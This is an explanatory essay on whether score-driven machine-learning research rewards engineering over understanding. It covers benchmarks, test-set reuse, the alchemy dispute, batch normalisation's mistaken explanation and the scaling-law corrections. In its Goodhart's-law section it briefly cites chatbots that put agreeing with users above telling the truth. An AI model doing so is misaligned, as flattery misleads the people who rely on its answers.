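# Why well-defined machine-learning objectives reward engineering over understanding

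## Measurable targets, understanding, and the claim that connects them

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by hand, as older programs did. Most of its recent successes come from deep learning, which uses neural networks, large mathematical functions with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough adjustments, the network can translate, write code or label photographs. Its engineers can inspect every parameter and still be unable to explain how the network does these things.

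Machine-learning researchers mostly judge a method by its score on a shared task, called a benchmark, which any other group can check. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the practice of justifying a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best score so far. Beating that score is a well-scoped objective because everyone can agree on whether a method worked without knowing why.

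Some researchers think this arrangement is harmful. They argue that people who pursue a metric will use whatever improves it, that much of this will be engineering nobody can explain, and that AI systems will therefore grow more capable faster than anyone comes to understand them. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, objects to engineering that "prioritizes metrics over understanding". Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, likewise describes capabilities advancing faster than the science needed to explain them in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*.

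### Loss and perplexity

For language models the central number is the pre-training loss. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Pre-training is the long first phase of training, in which the model does this over an enormous body of text. For each token that actually comes next, take the probability p that the model gave it and compute −ln p. A token with a predicted probability of 1 costs nothing, and a token with a predicted probability of 1 in 100 costs about 4.6. The loss L is the average cost over all N tokens:

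L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 to the next three tokens of a sentence. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 2.30 and 4.61, and the loss is their average, 2.53. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural, and a lower loss is better. Researchers normally report the loss on held-out text, which the model did not train on, because a model can score well on its training text by memorising it.

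Losses in nats are hard to picture, so people often convert them into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, has a target loss of 3.28 nats. Since e^3.28 is about 26.6, a model that just reaches the target is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 26.6 equally likely tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000 and a loss of 10.8 nats.

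A careful team can detect a drop in loss of only 0.01 nats, which lowers the perplexity by 1 percent. But the loss doesn't show how a model reached it. One model may have reached 3.28 through a deep insight into how networks learn, and another may have reached the same score through forty small adjustments found by trial and error. Nobody has a formula that turns a loss into a list of abilities, either.

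### Sample efficiency and compute efficiency

One can fix a loss and measure the resources needed to reach it, instead of measuring how low the loss goes. For sample efficiency, also known as data efficiency, the resource is training data. If an old method needs 10 billion tokens to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 4 billion, the new method is 10/4 = 2.5 times as sample-efficient at that loss. The ratio may be different at another loss.

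Compute efficiency is the same kind of ratio with computation in place of data, and a method can improve one while worsening the other. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Suppose a model with four times the parameters reaches the same loss on half the tokens (the figures are invented, though larger models do generally need less data). It is twice as sample-efficient, but it uses 4 × ½ = 2 times the computation, so it is half as compute-efficient. Training on the same text several times also uses more computation without new data. A laboratory short of chips would therefore prefer different methods from one short of text, and "efficiency" is ambiguous unless the resource is named.

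### What would count as understanding

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, trying to distinguish research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more capable, describes engineering as primarily an attempt to make things work and science as primarily an attempt to find out how they work. Trying a new rule for updating the parameters is engineering if a team keeps the rule because the loss fell, but science if the team is testing an explanation and would have learned as much had the loss gone up. Ngo especially wants a science of what happens inside trained networks. On this view, most of the field resembles the psychology of the 1950s, when behaviourists studied what animals did and declined to speculate about what went on in their heads.

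In this report, somebody understands a system when they know why it behaves as it does, well enough to predict new cases before anyone has tested them. The prediction requirement distinguishes understanding from a plausible story told afterwards. Nguyen sets three criteria for scientific knowledge of AI, that results be reproducible, predictable and explainable, and finds that deep learning does best on reproducibility, since other groups can copy code and data. Prediction is less consistent. The best-known success is the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's final loss from its size, data and computation. Such formulas have held across many orders of magnitude, so a laboratory can forecast the loss of a huge training run before paying for it. But they don't explain why the loss follows the curve, so they meet only the predictive half of the definition.

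A theory that derived the curve would meet the other half. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists ten open directions for theorists, including predicting scaling laws and eliminating hyperparameters, the settings that engineers now choose by hand before training starts. Both would be very useful to someone who cared only about the score, so the dispute over targets isn't between useful and useless research.

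Diaz-Rodriguez describes a study aimed at explanation as a chain from an idea, to a "signature" that the idea predicts in real networks, to an experiment that looks for that signature. In one example, theorists studied simple models that sort inputs into classes. They proved that even after the standard training method has classified every training example correctly, it keeps shifting the boundary between the classes towards the position with the widest margin on either side. If something similar holds in deep networks, the margin should keep growing after the training error reaches zero. Lyu and Li found this pattern in networks trained on images, where the training error stayed flat and so would not have revealed it.

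### From a number to a neglect of explanation

The claim is really a chain of four smaller claims, and they are not equally secure:

1. A score records how well a method did and omits why.
2. Researchers can test small changes quickly, so they test a great many of them.
3. Credit and money go to whoever improves the score.
4. A measure that people push hard drifts away from what it used to stand for.

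Hardly anyone disputes that scores leave out causes. The usual remedy is the ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a method and see what changes. Ablations show which part affected the score, but rarely why. Diaz-Rodriguez adds that when no hypothesis guides them, they produce findings that later researchers can neither build on nor contradict.

This narrowness has a decent defence, however. In their history of AI research, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) contrast two ways of evaluating science. In the "organic" way, a community slowly weighs many virtues, such as accuracy, simplicity and explanatory power. In the "formal" way, it settles on one or a few and measures them, which gives fast and unambiguous answers. Defenders of benchmarks can add that a score is hard to manipulate, while a researcher who designs an experiment around a favourite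 idea may tune it, without noticing, until it supports the idea. Diaz-Rodriguez raises this objection and replies that negative controls, cases where the idea predicts no effect, can make such experiments just as rigorous. Perhaps they can, but the same researcher also picks the controls, whereas a shared test set comes from somebody else.

Machine learning differs from other sciences most in its speed. Nguyen points out that developers optimise the same number that is used to judge a system, so evaluation and improvement form a tight loop. Medicine has no equivalent, because doctors can't test two hundred variants of a drug on patients within a week. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht has compared machine-learning practice to a "massively parallel genetic algorithm" that pursues goals where incremental progress is possible and ignores the rest. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026)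 quote this comparison in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, and add that an established method comes with years of tuned settings, training recipes and software. Researchers have to rebuild much of that for a new method before its score is even comparable, so a small change to the established method nearly always looks like the better choice.

In the 1980s, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began giving grants to whichever team reached the highest accuracy on unseen data. Koch and Peterson report that record scores later became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the major conferences. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes them on the consequence for careers, that "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". One exception is the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial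 networks, in which two networks improve by competing with each other. It made no claim to beat existing methods, and a reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. Lotfi and colleagues use this case to show how badly the usual criteria fit a new idea. But the conference accepted the paper, which became one of the most cited in the field, and this suggests that reviewers can look past a score at least sometimes.

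The last step in the argument is Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In the popular version of the law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Nguyen's example is chatbots that prioritize agreeing with the user over telling the truth.

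Held-out loss is harder to cheat than most targets. As long as the test text is really new to the model, the only way to lower the loss is to predict text better. The change that matters for the claim is that good scores have become much weaker evidence of insight in the people who achieved them. Nguyen argues that before deep learning, better performance usually required a better algorithm, and designing one took expertise and understanding. Researchers then discovered that they could keep improving many methods simply by adding data and computation.

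### A weak version and a strong version

People do not always mean the same thing by this claim. In the weak version, well-scoped objectives do not reward understanding, so a researcher who explains a result gets no more reward than one who only obtains it. This is close to true by definition and, on its own, fairly harmless. A 100-metre race doesn't reward knowledge of physiology either, and this does no harm to the study of physiology.

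The strong version of the claim is that the targets crowd out understanding, leaving the field with less of it than it would otherwise have had. Lotfi and colleagues hold a view of this kind. They borrow the biological term "exaptation" for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another, as when bones from the jaws of early mammals became part of the middle ear. They argue that ideas are similar and have to survive their unfashionable years to find their eventual use, and that fewer survive when a single criterion decides who gets published and funded. Their examples include neural machine translation, which researchers had tried by 1997 but which an older statistical approach overshadowed until about 2014.

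They worry most about questions such as whether a system is safe or interpretable. Researchers can check whether a speech recogniser transcribed a word correctly, but for safety they first have to work out what would count as success. If funding goes only to work that can already be scored, they may never do so.

Koch and Peterson provide larger-scale evidence, estimating how many papers appeared each year on different families of methods between 1993 and 2018. They found that work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013 while work on the others stayed flat. Because AI research as a whole was growing very fast, the other methods' share of it shrank.

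This is real evidence that the range of methods has narrowed, but it doesn't measure how much the field understands. A field could drop nine methods out of ten and study the remaining one more closely. Output that stays flat has not fallen, and in a fast-growing field explanatory work can increase even as its share shrinks every year. Supporting the strong version of the claim would require a comparison with a world that had no such targets, which nobody can observe.

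Two pieces of history count against the strong version in its simplest form. In the decades before benchmarks, AI researchers had generous funding and freedom to explore, and by Koch and Peterson's account they split into hostile camps that could not settle their disputes. Evidently, removing the scores does not produce understanding by itself. And in the 1990s and 2000s, benchmarks coexisted with a flourishing mathematical theory of learning. Data and computing power were scarce then, several kinds of method had similar accuracy, and reviewers and theorists still had a say in which was best. A single method took over only after 2012, when greater scale began to improve results so reliably. If that is right, a numerical target crowds out understanding mostly when there is also an easy and dependable way to improve the number without understanding anything. Even since 2012, explanation hasn't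 died out. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* presents five lines of evidence that a theory is beginning to emerge.

### An invented budget

A toy calculation with made-up numbers helps show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a team has 1,000 GPU-hours, a GPU being the type of chip researchers use to train networks. The team can try 200 small changes at 5 hours each, where each change has a 2 percent chance of improving the target by 1 percent. Or it can use all the hours on one explanatory study, which has a 10 percent chance of leading to a 20 percent improvement.

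| Use of the 1,000 GPU-hours | Expected gain | Chance of no gain at all |
|---|---|---|
| 200 small changes | about 4% | about 2% |
| One study with a 10% chance of success | 2% | 90% |
| One study with a 30% chance of success | 6% | 70% |

The study is the better investment if its chance of success is above 20 percent. At 10 percent, a team that skips it is behaving sensibly.

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. Even where the study has the higher expected gain, it leaves the team with nothing to show seven times out of ten, while the small changes almost always yield something. A doctoral student with one budget and a thesis deadline will therefore choose the small changes, although a funder with a hundred such budgets should choose the studies, because the average gain over that many will be close to the expected gain. So sensible researchers who care about science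 can still neglect explanation, even when it is the quickest way to improve the target.

The table's figures depend on the team recognising a 1 percent gain when it sees one. But training runs vary by chance, and Diaz-Rodriguez cites work showing that this variation can exceed reported gains. If 5 percent of the roughly 196 worthless changes happened to look good, the team would adopt about 10 of them along with its 4 real improvements. Repeating the runs would filter these out, but the team could then test fewer changes. The team may also run out of easy small improvements. If the success rate then falls from 2 percent to 1, the expected gain from small changes halves, and the study matches it even at its original 10 percent.

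An explanation can also help other people later. Suppose a successful study doubled the success rate of small changes, from 2 percent to 4, over the next ten budgets of the same size. Each budget would then bring in about 8 percent instead of 4, for a total of 40 extra points. A 10 percent chance of 40 points is worth 4 points. Adding the original 2 makes 6, compared with 4 from the small changes. But much of the extra gain might go to rival teams, and they would get the credit for it on a leaderboard.

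The claim therefore depends on empirical facts about research: how often small changes succeed, how quickly they run out, how often explanations lead to improvements, and who benefits when they do. The success rate of small changes is the easiest to estimate, at least where a contest or laboratory keeps a full log of its attempts. Explanatory studies are harder to count because, as Diaz-Rodriguez notes, the field underreports negative results, and a study that explained nothing rarely becomes a paper.

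## Shared test sets and the rule of beating the best score, from the 1980s to 2019

In 1959 Bill Highleyman, a doctoral student working on handwritten characters, set out many of the principles of a modern benchmark in his thesis, and he mailed his dataset to other researchers. Sharing test data became widespread only in the late 1980s, when DARPA based grants on accuracy. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *fairness and machine learning*, count TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, among the oldest benchmark datasets.

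In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka list four parts of a benchmark: a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and test examples, a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, the problem is to identify a handwritten digit from a small greyscale image, and the score is the share of test digits a model gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87 percent, so researchers can no longer learn much from MNIST about which method is better.

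### The iron rule

Researchers can do whatever they like with the training examples, as long as the finished model does well on the test examples. Hardt and Recht (2021), in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, call this a variant of trial and error. The statistical justification is that accuracy on the test examples estimates accuracy on new examples of the same kind, provided the test examples are a random sample and nobody used them to build the model. With 10,000 test examples, the estimate is usually within one percentage point.

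Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes the arrangement with two ideas from the philosophy of science. The first is "anything goes," Paul Feyerabend's slogan for the view that science has no fixed method. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the institute's summary of Hardt's research, describes the benchmark as the only restraint on a community that otherwise works this way. The second is the "iron rule," which comes from Michael Strevens, a philosopher at New York University. In Strevens's version, which he discusses on the podcast episode *Scientific Irrationality with Michael Strevens*, scientists must settle their differences of opinion with empirical tests. The rule restricts what scientists publish but leaves them free to think what they like, according to *The Machine Stops*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

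Hardt keeps this division between private freedom and public discipline, but in his version the public test compares models rather than explanations. In *The Iron Rule of Explanation*, Strevens imagines two scientists arguing about heat. One explains it with a single fluid and the other with two kinds of thing, and each has sensible reasons to find the other's theory implausible. They can still test their explanations by agreeing on an experiment for which the two theories predict different results. Teams that submit models to a leaderboard never have to predict anything about why their models work, so the winning team publishes its explanation untested.

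### Why reusing a test set should have failed

The statistical argument assumes that nobody designs a model with knowledge of earlier test results. Benchmark users routinely break this assumption, because each group reads the published scores and builds on whatever did well. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a result showing that a designer who has seen the scores of i earlier models on a test of N examples can inflate the next score by an amount that grows with √(i/N), even if the model has no skill at the task.

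Suppose someone tries to cheat on a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions by submitting 100 answer sheets filled in by coin flips. Each sheet scores close to 50 percent. The cheater reverses all the answers on the sheets that scored below 50 percent, then answers each question by majority vote across the 100 sheets. The vote scores about 53 percent. With 10,000 sheets, it would score about 79 percent.

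Nobody cheats this crudely on a real benchmark, but thousands of researchers do something similar by accident when they keep whatever raised the score. The obvious places to look for damage were the two main image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In ImageNet, models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It made deep learning famous in 2012, when a network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten categories, and more than 15,000 papers have reported results on it.

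Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10 in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points. They extended the work to ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected images from around the same period as the originals on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that the ImageNet team had used, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. They then tested about a decade's worth of published models on 10,000 new images.

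| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model did worse, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order hardly changed. Recht and colleagues divide the fall in a model's score into three gaps:

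total drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling gap

The adaptivity gap comes from tuning models to the old test images, the distribution gap from systematic differences between the old and new images, and the sampling gap from chance. Chance can't explain a drop of 11 points on 10,000 images. If tuning were the cause, later models should have dropped most, since their designers had seen the most test results, and gains on the old test should have shrunk on the new one. But on ImageNet, new accuracy is roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a rise from 70 to 80 percent on the old test corresponds to a slightly larger rise on the new one, from 57.5 to 68.6 percent.

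The most likely cause is therefore a difference between the images. The team also built a version of the new test from the photographs that the most workers had matched to the category. Average accuracy was about 2 points higher on this version than on the original test, but about 12 points lower on the main version, although all the labels in both versions were correct.

They offer a simple model of how harder images could produce this pattern. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. At a difficulty of 0, classifiers with skills of 1 and 2 get 84 and 98 percent right. At a difficulty of 0.4, they get 73 and 95 percent. The weaker classifier loses about four times as many points, but the order stays the same. The skills and difficulties in this example are invented, but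 the scores are close to those on CIFAR-10, where one of the weakest models fell from 85.6 to 73.1 percent and the best from 98.4 to 95.5.

The experiment can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount. It also doesn't explain why years of reusing the test set did so little harm. The models may have been too similar for anyone to exploit the test set's quirks, or the rule of beating the best score may have limited the damage. An algorithm called the Ladder protects competitions by limiting what entrants can learn from their test results, and its inventors, Blum and Hardt, suggest that the research community does something similar without meaning to. If researchers ignore any result that fails to set a record, most submissions reveal very little about the test set.

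### Rankings and scores

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concedes nearly every standard criticism of benchmarks and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He defends them because model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores do not. The strongest evidence for this is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images, chosen by their captions, that Salaudeen and Hardt designed to resemble ImageNet only in its size and number of categories. They trained six influential model designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessor by a similar proportion to its improvement there.

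Outside image recognition, the evidence is more mixed. *The Benchmark Lottery* is named for the worry that a method may look best because of the tasks a benchmark happens to include. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, estimates that two independent collections of 54 such datasets would rank about 7 percent of model pairs in opposite orders. That level of agreement is enough to tell a strong method from a weak one, but a narrow win over the previous best method could easily be reversed on a second collection.

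Still, competition on ImageNet did produce better image classifiers, so critics who think chasing scores harmed the field need a reason other than fake progress. Ali Rahimi had given one in December 2017.

### The alchemy dispute

Rahimi, then at Google, and Benjamin Recht won the Test of Time award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an earlier paper. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Alchemists made useful discoveries, and Rahimi meant that machine learning had also come to depend on tricks that work well but hardly anybody understands.

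Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argues that inventions nearly always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. LeCun compares using only methods with a good theory to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

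LeCun is right about the order, but theory can come long after invention. Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, more than a century after the first commercial steam engines. LeCun also replies to a demand that Rahimi and Recht say they never made. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they explain that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, like the controlled ones physicists run, and that they were not asking anyone to invent less. They objected that experiment in machine learning had come to mean "beating benchmarks". They also correct an example from their talk, which had presented a training failure after a change in rounding as a sign that the standard training methods are unstable. The cause was an ordinary software bug. A colleague found that the new rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero.

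The sharpest disagreement is over why the field turned away from neural networks. LeCun says researchers abandoned them for more than ten years because they lacked mathematical guarantees, despite ample evidence that they worked. Lotfi and colleagues say researchers followed the benchmark scores, which in the late 1990s and early 2000s made a rival method, the support vector machine, look stronger. Both accounts could be partly true, since support vector machines had good theory as well as good scores.

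### Four faults in the literature

Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt made the complaint more specific in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They name four faults: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify where an improvement came from, using mathematics to impress rather than clarify, and using words loosely. They take their examples from established researchers, including themselves. Lipton recalls that when he was a student, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations because reviewers like them.

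Their main example of a misidentified improvement comes from language models, where a series of papers had reported better results from complicated new network designs. Melis and colleagues gave each design an equally thorough search for good settings, and the best results came from the LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997. The published improvements had come from more careful tuning. The reported scores were genuine, but anyone who read those papers to learn what makes a good language model would have been misled.

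Lipton and Steinhardt speculate that strong results lead reviewers to excuse weak arguments. Few of the critics wanted to get rid of benchmarks. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) warns about overfitting to benchmarks but adds that without them researchers have only rhetoric and anecdotes that nobody can compare.

### Batch normalisation

The clearest case of speculation passing for explanation is batch normalisation, which Rahimi had also singled out. A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer has many units that each produce a number for every example. During training the computer processes examples in batches. Batch normalisation takes the numbers x that one unit produces across a batch, subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learns:

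z = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

If a unit produces 2, 4 and 6 for three examples, μ is 4 and σ is about 1.63. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the next layer receives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. It would receive the same three numbers if the unit had produced 200, 400 and 600.

*Batch Normalization* (2015), by Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, introduced a method that made training faster and more stable. Researchers adopted it because it improved results on ImageNet, and within about three years the paper had more than 6,000 citations. Ioffe and Szegedy said the method worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in a layer's inputs that occurs whenever training changes the layers before it. Later layers have to keep adapting to these changes, and batch normalisation was supposed to help by keeping the mean and spread of the inputs steady.

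As Lipton and Steinhardt point out, the 2015 paper never specifies how to measure the shift, so nobody could say whether the explanation was true. Other researchers repeated the explanation anyway, and one paper called the problem "well-known".

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained three versions of a standard image network on CIFAR-10: one without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added after each batch-normalisation layer. They changed the mean and spread of the noise at every training step, which restored the instability that batch normalisation was supposed to remove. If the explanation were right, the third network should have lost most of the benefit.

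The third network trained almost as well as the second and much better than the first, even though its layers' inputs were less stable than the first network's. The noise was strong enough to matter, because the network without batch normalisation failed to train at all when the team added the same amount to it.

The team also tried a second definition of shift, closer to the idea of a layer having to adapt, because a defender of the old explanation could object that the mean and spread are the wrong things to measure. Training changes each layer in the direction given by its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in the layer's parameters. The team computed a layer's gradient before and after updating all the layers beneath it, and took the difference as the shift. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation often had more shift than networks without it.

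Their own explanation is that batch normalisation makes the loss a smoother function of the parameters. A gradient is only reliable near the point where the computer calculates it, but it stays reliable over a longer distance when the loss is smooth, so the computer can safely take larger steps and train faster. The team measured how much the gradient changed along the direction of each step, and early in training the change was nearly a hundred times smaller with batch normalisation. They also tried other ways of rescaling the numbers, which left the inputs less stable than in an ordinary network but still smoothed the loss and worked about as well.

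The new explanation has much better support than the old one, but it isn't settled. The team's theorems cover a single batch-normalisation layer at a single training step. In *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018) accept the evidence against internal covariate shift but suggest that at least part of the benefit comes from letting training adjust the length and direction of the parameters separately. The survey *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) presents smoothing as a proved effect that can be large under certain conditions.

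For three years, then, one of the most widely used methods in deep learning had an explanation that was probably wrong, and leaderboard scores did not reveal the problem. The correction came from inside the field, through the kind of simple experiment that Rahimi and Recht had asked for. Santurkar and colleagues cite Rahimi and Recht's talk and thank them for comments. The experiment took little compute and set no records, as its network reached 83 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the best models were above 98. It is less clear how often explanations of less famous methods get corrected, because researchers have more reason to study a technique with 6,000 citations carefully than one with 50, which probably never gets such a study.

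### What a score can support

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a framework from psychological testing to work out which conclusions a benchmark can justify. They write M(F) ∧ A → I to mean that measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, support an inference I. The paper covers five kinds of inference.

| Conclusion from a good or bad score | What else has to be true |
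|---|---|
| The model will do as well on new data of the same kind | The test examples are a large random sample, independent of the model |
| It will do as well on other benchmarks | Results are stable across datasets and scoring rules |
| It is this good at the task in general | The problem, the categories and the scoring rule represent the task |
| No model could do much better | The models are varied, the dataset is large, and it includes the relevant information |
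| People should use it for some purpose | The score reflects usefulness, and use is fair and has no harmful wider effects |

ImageNet does well on the second row if the conclusion is about rankings, and badly if it is about scores. The third row is harder, because about a fifth of ImageNet's pictures could reasonably have more than one label but each has only one. The main contest therefore gave models five guesses per picture. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a model gets full marks for answering "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" and none for listing two other kinds of schnauzer and some objects in the background.

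The example in the fourth row is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which 160 models predicted how teenagers' lives had turned out from surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.19 for school grades. The surveys may have left out what matters or covered too few families, so the low score doesn't establish that lives are unpredictable.

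None of the five conclusions is about why a method works. Batch normalisation's results on ImageNet were good evidence that it improves training, but no assumption in the table would make them evidence about whether it does so by reducing internal covariate shift. To test that explanation, someone had to set up a case in which it predicted that batch normalisation would fail.

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues make a similar demand of researchers who give language models personality or intelligence tests. On a personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, human averages lie near the middle. A model that gives the same answer to every question can also score near the middle, because some items have reversed wording. A human-like average is therefore little evidence that the model has anything like a personality.

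Even rankings, the part of benchmarking that held up best, are less dependable for language models. In the essay, Hardt gives two reasons. First, nobody outside a laboratory knows how much material resembling the test was in a model's training data, so a worse model may win because it trained on more of it. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before comparing them. Second, many benchmarks now combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and the result can depend on which other models take part. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks out of five, and a model earns one point for each rival it beats on each task. A wins by 3 points to 2. If a weak model C is added that comes last on A's three tasks but second on B's two, A has 6 points and B has 7, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

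## Pre-training loss becomes the number to lower, from 2020

Hardt's two complaints about ranking language models apply less within a single laboratory. The laboratory knows what its models trained on, and if it judges them by pre-training loss, it has one score instead of results from dozens of tasks to combine. Since 2020, laboratories have also been able to forecast that score using scaling laws.

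Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss fell along a smooth curve. Given plenty of data and computation, a model with N parameters reached a loss of roughly

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, which means that each doubling of the parameters cuts the loss by the same proportion, here about 5 percent. The team found similar formulas for data and computation, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The design of the network mattered surprisingly little. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 moved the loss by only a few percent, as long as the number of parameters stayed the same.

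A laboratory could now estimate the loss it would reach with a given amount of computation, and work out how to divide that computation between a bigger model and more data. In 2020, the advice for a laboratory with ten times as much computation was to make its model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Several very large models favoured size over data in this way. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

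### The Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned this advice. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since even a perfect predictor can't know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training. The fit supplies all five constants.

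"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so a run with ten times the computation should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. It attributed the earlier result from Kaplan's team partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Engineers normally lower this rate towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model and judged shorter runs by losses taken partway through longer ones, when the rate was still high. Those losses were higher than a short run with its own schedule would have reached. Small runs therefore seemed to need more data than they did, which made the need for data seem to grow more slowly with computation than it does.

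To test the new advice, the team trained Chinchilla with roughly as much computation as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

The advice was sound, but the published constants were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a figure by converting the position and colour of each dot back into numbers. The published formula fitted these runs badly. It also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had trained on 20 and the paper's other two methods agreed with 20. Hoffmann's team confirmed the cause: their fitting program had averaged errors that it should have summed, and so it stopped too early. The corrected formula is

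L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion, and N^0.3478 is about 5,915, so the size term is 482.01/5,915, or 0.0815. The same steps give the rest of the table.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor, E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
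| Loss from limited data | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Chinchilla lowered the loss by only 0.026 nats, but that was about 14 percent of the loss that could be removed, because most of the loss is irreducible.

The formula also gives the computation needed to lower the loss. If a laboratory always divides its budget in the best way, the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^−0.178, where C is the amount of computation. Ten times the computation removes about a third of this excess loss, and removing half takes about 49 times the computation. At Chinchilla's scale, a trick that lowers the loss by only 0.01 nats therefore helps as much as 45 percent more computation would. On a $100 million training run, that is equivalent to spending another $45 million, whether or not anyone can explain why the trick works.

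### How a laboratory uses the curve

Most of the work takes place on models far smaller than the one a laboratory intends to build. A typical procedure looks like this:

1. Choose a body of training text and hold some of it out for testing.
2. Train small models of several sizes with the current method, tune the hyperparameters at each size, and fit a curve through the best losses.
3. Make one change, perhaps to the arrangement of the layers, and train and tune the same sizes again.
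4. Keep the change if the new curve is lower and stays lower when extended to the size of the planned model.
5. Confirm the result on a somewhat larger model, then use the curve to divide the full budget between parameters and tokens.

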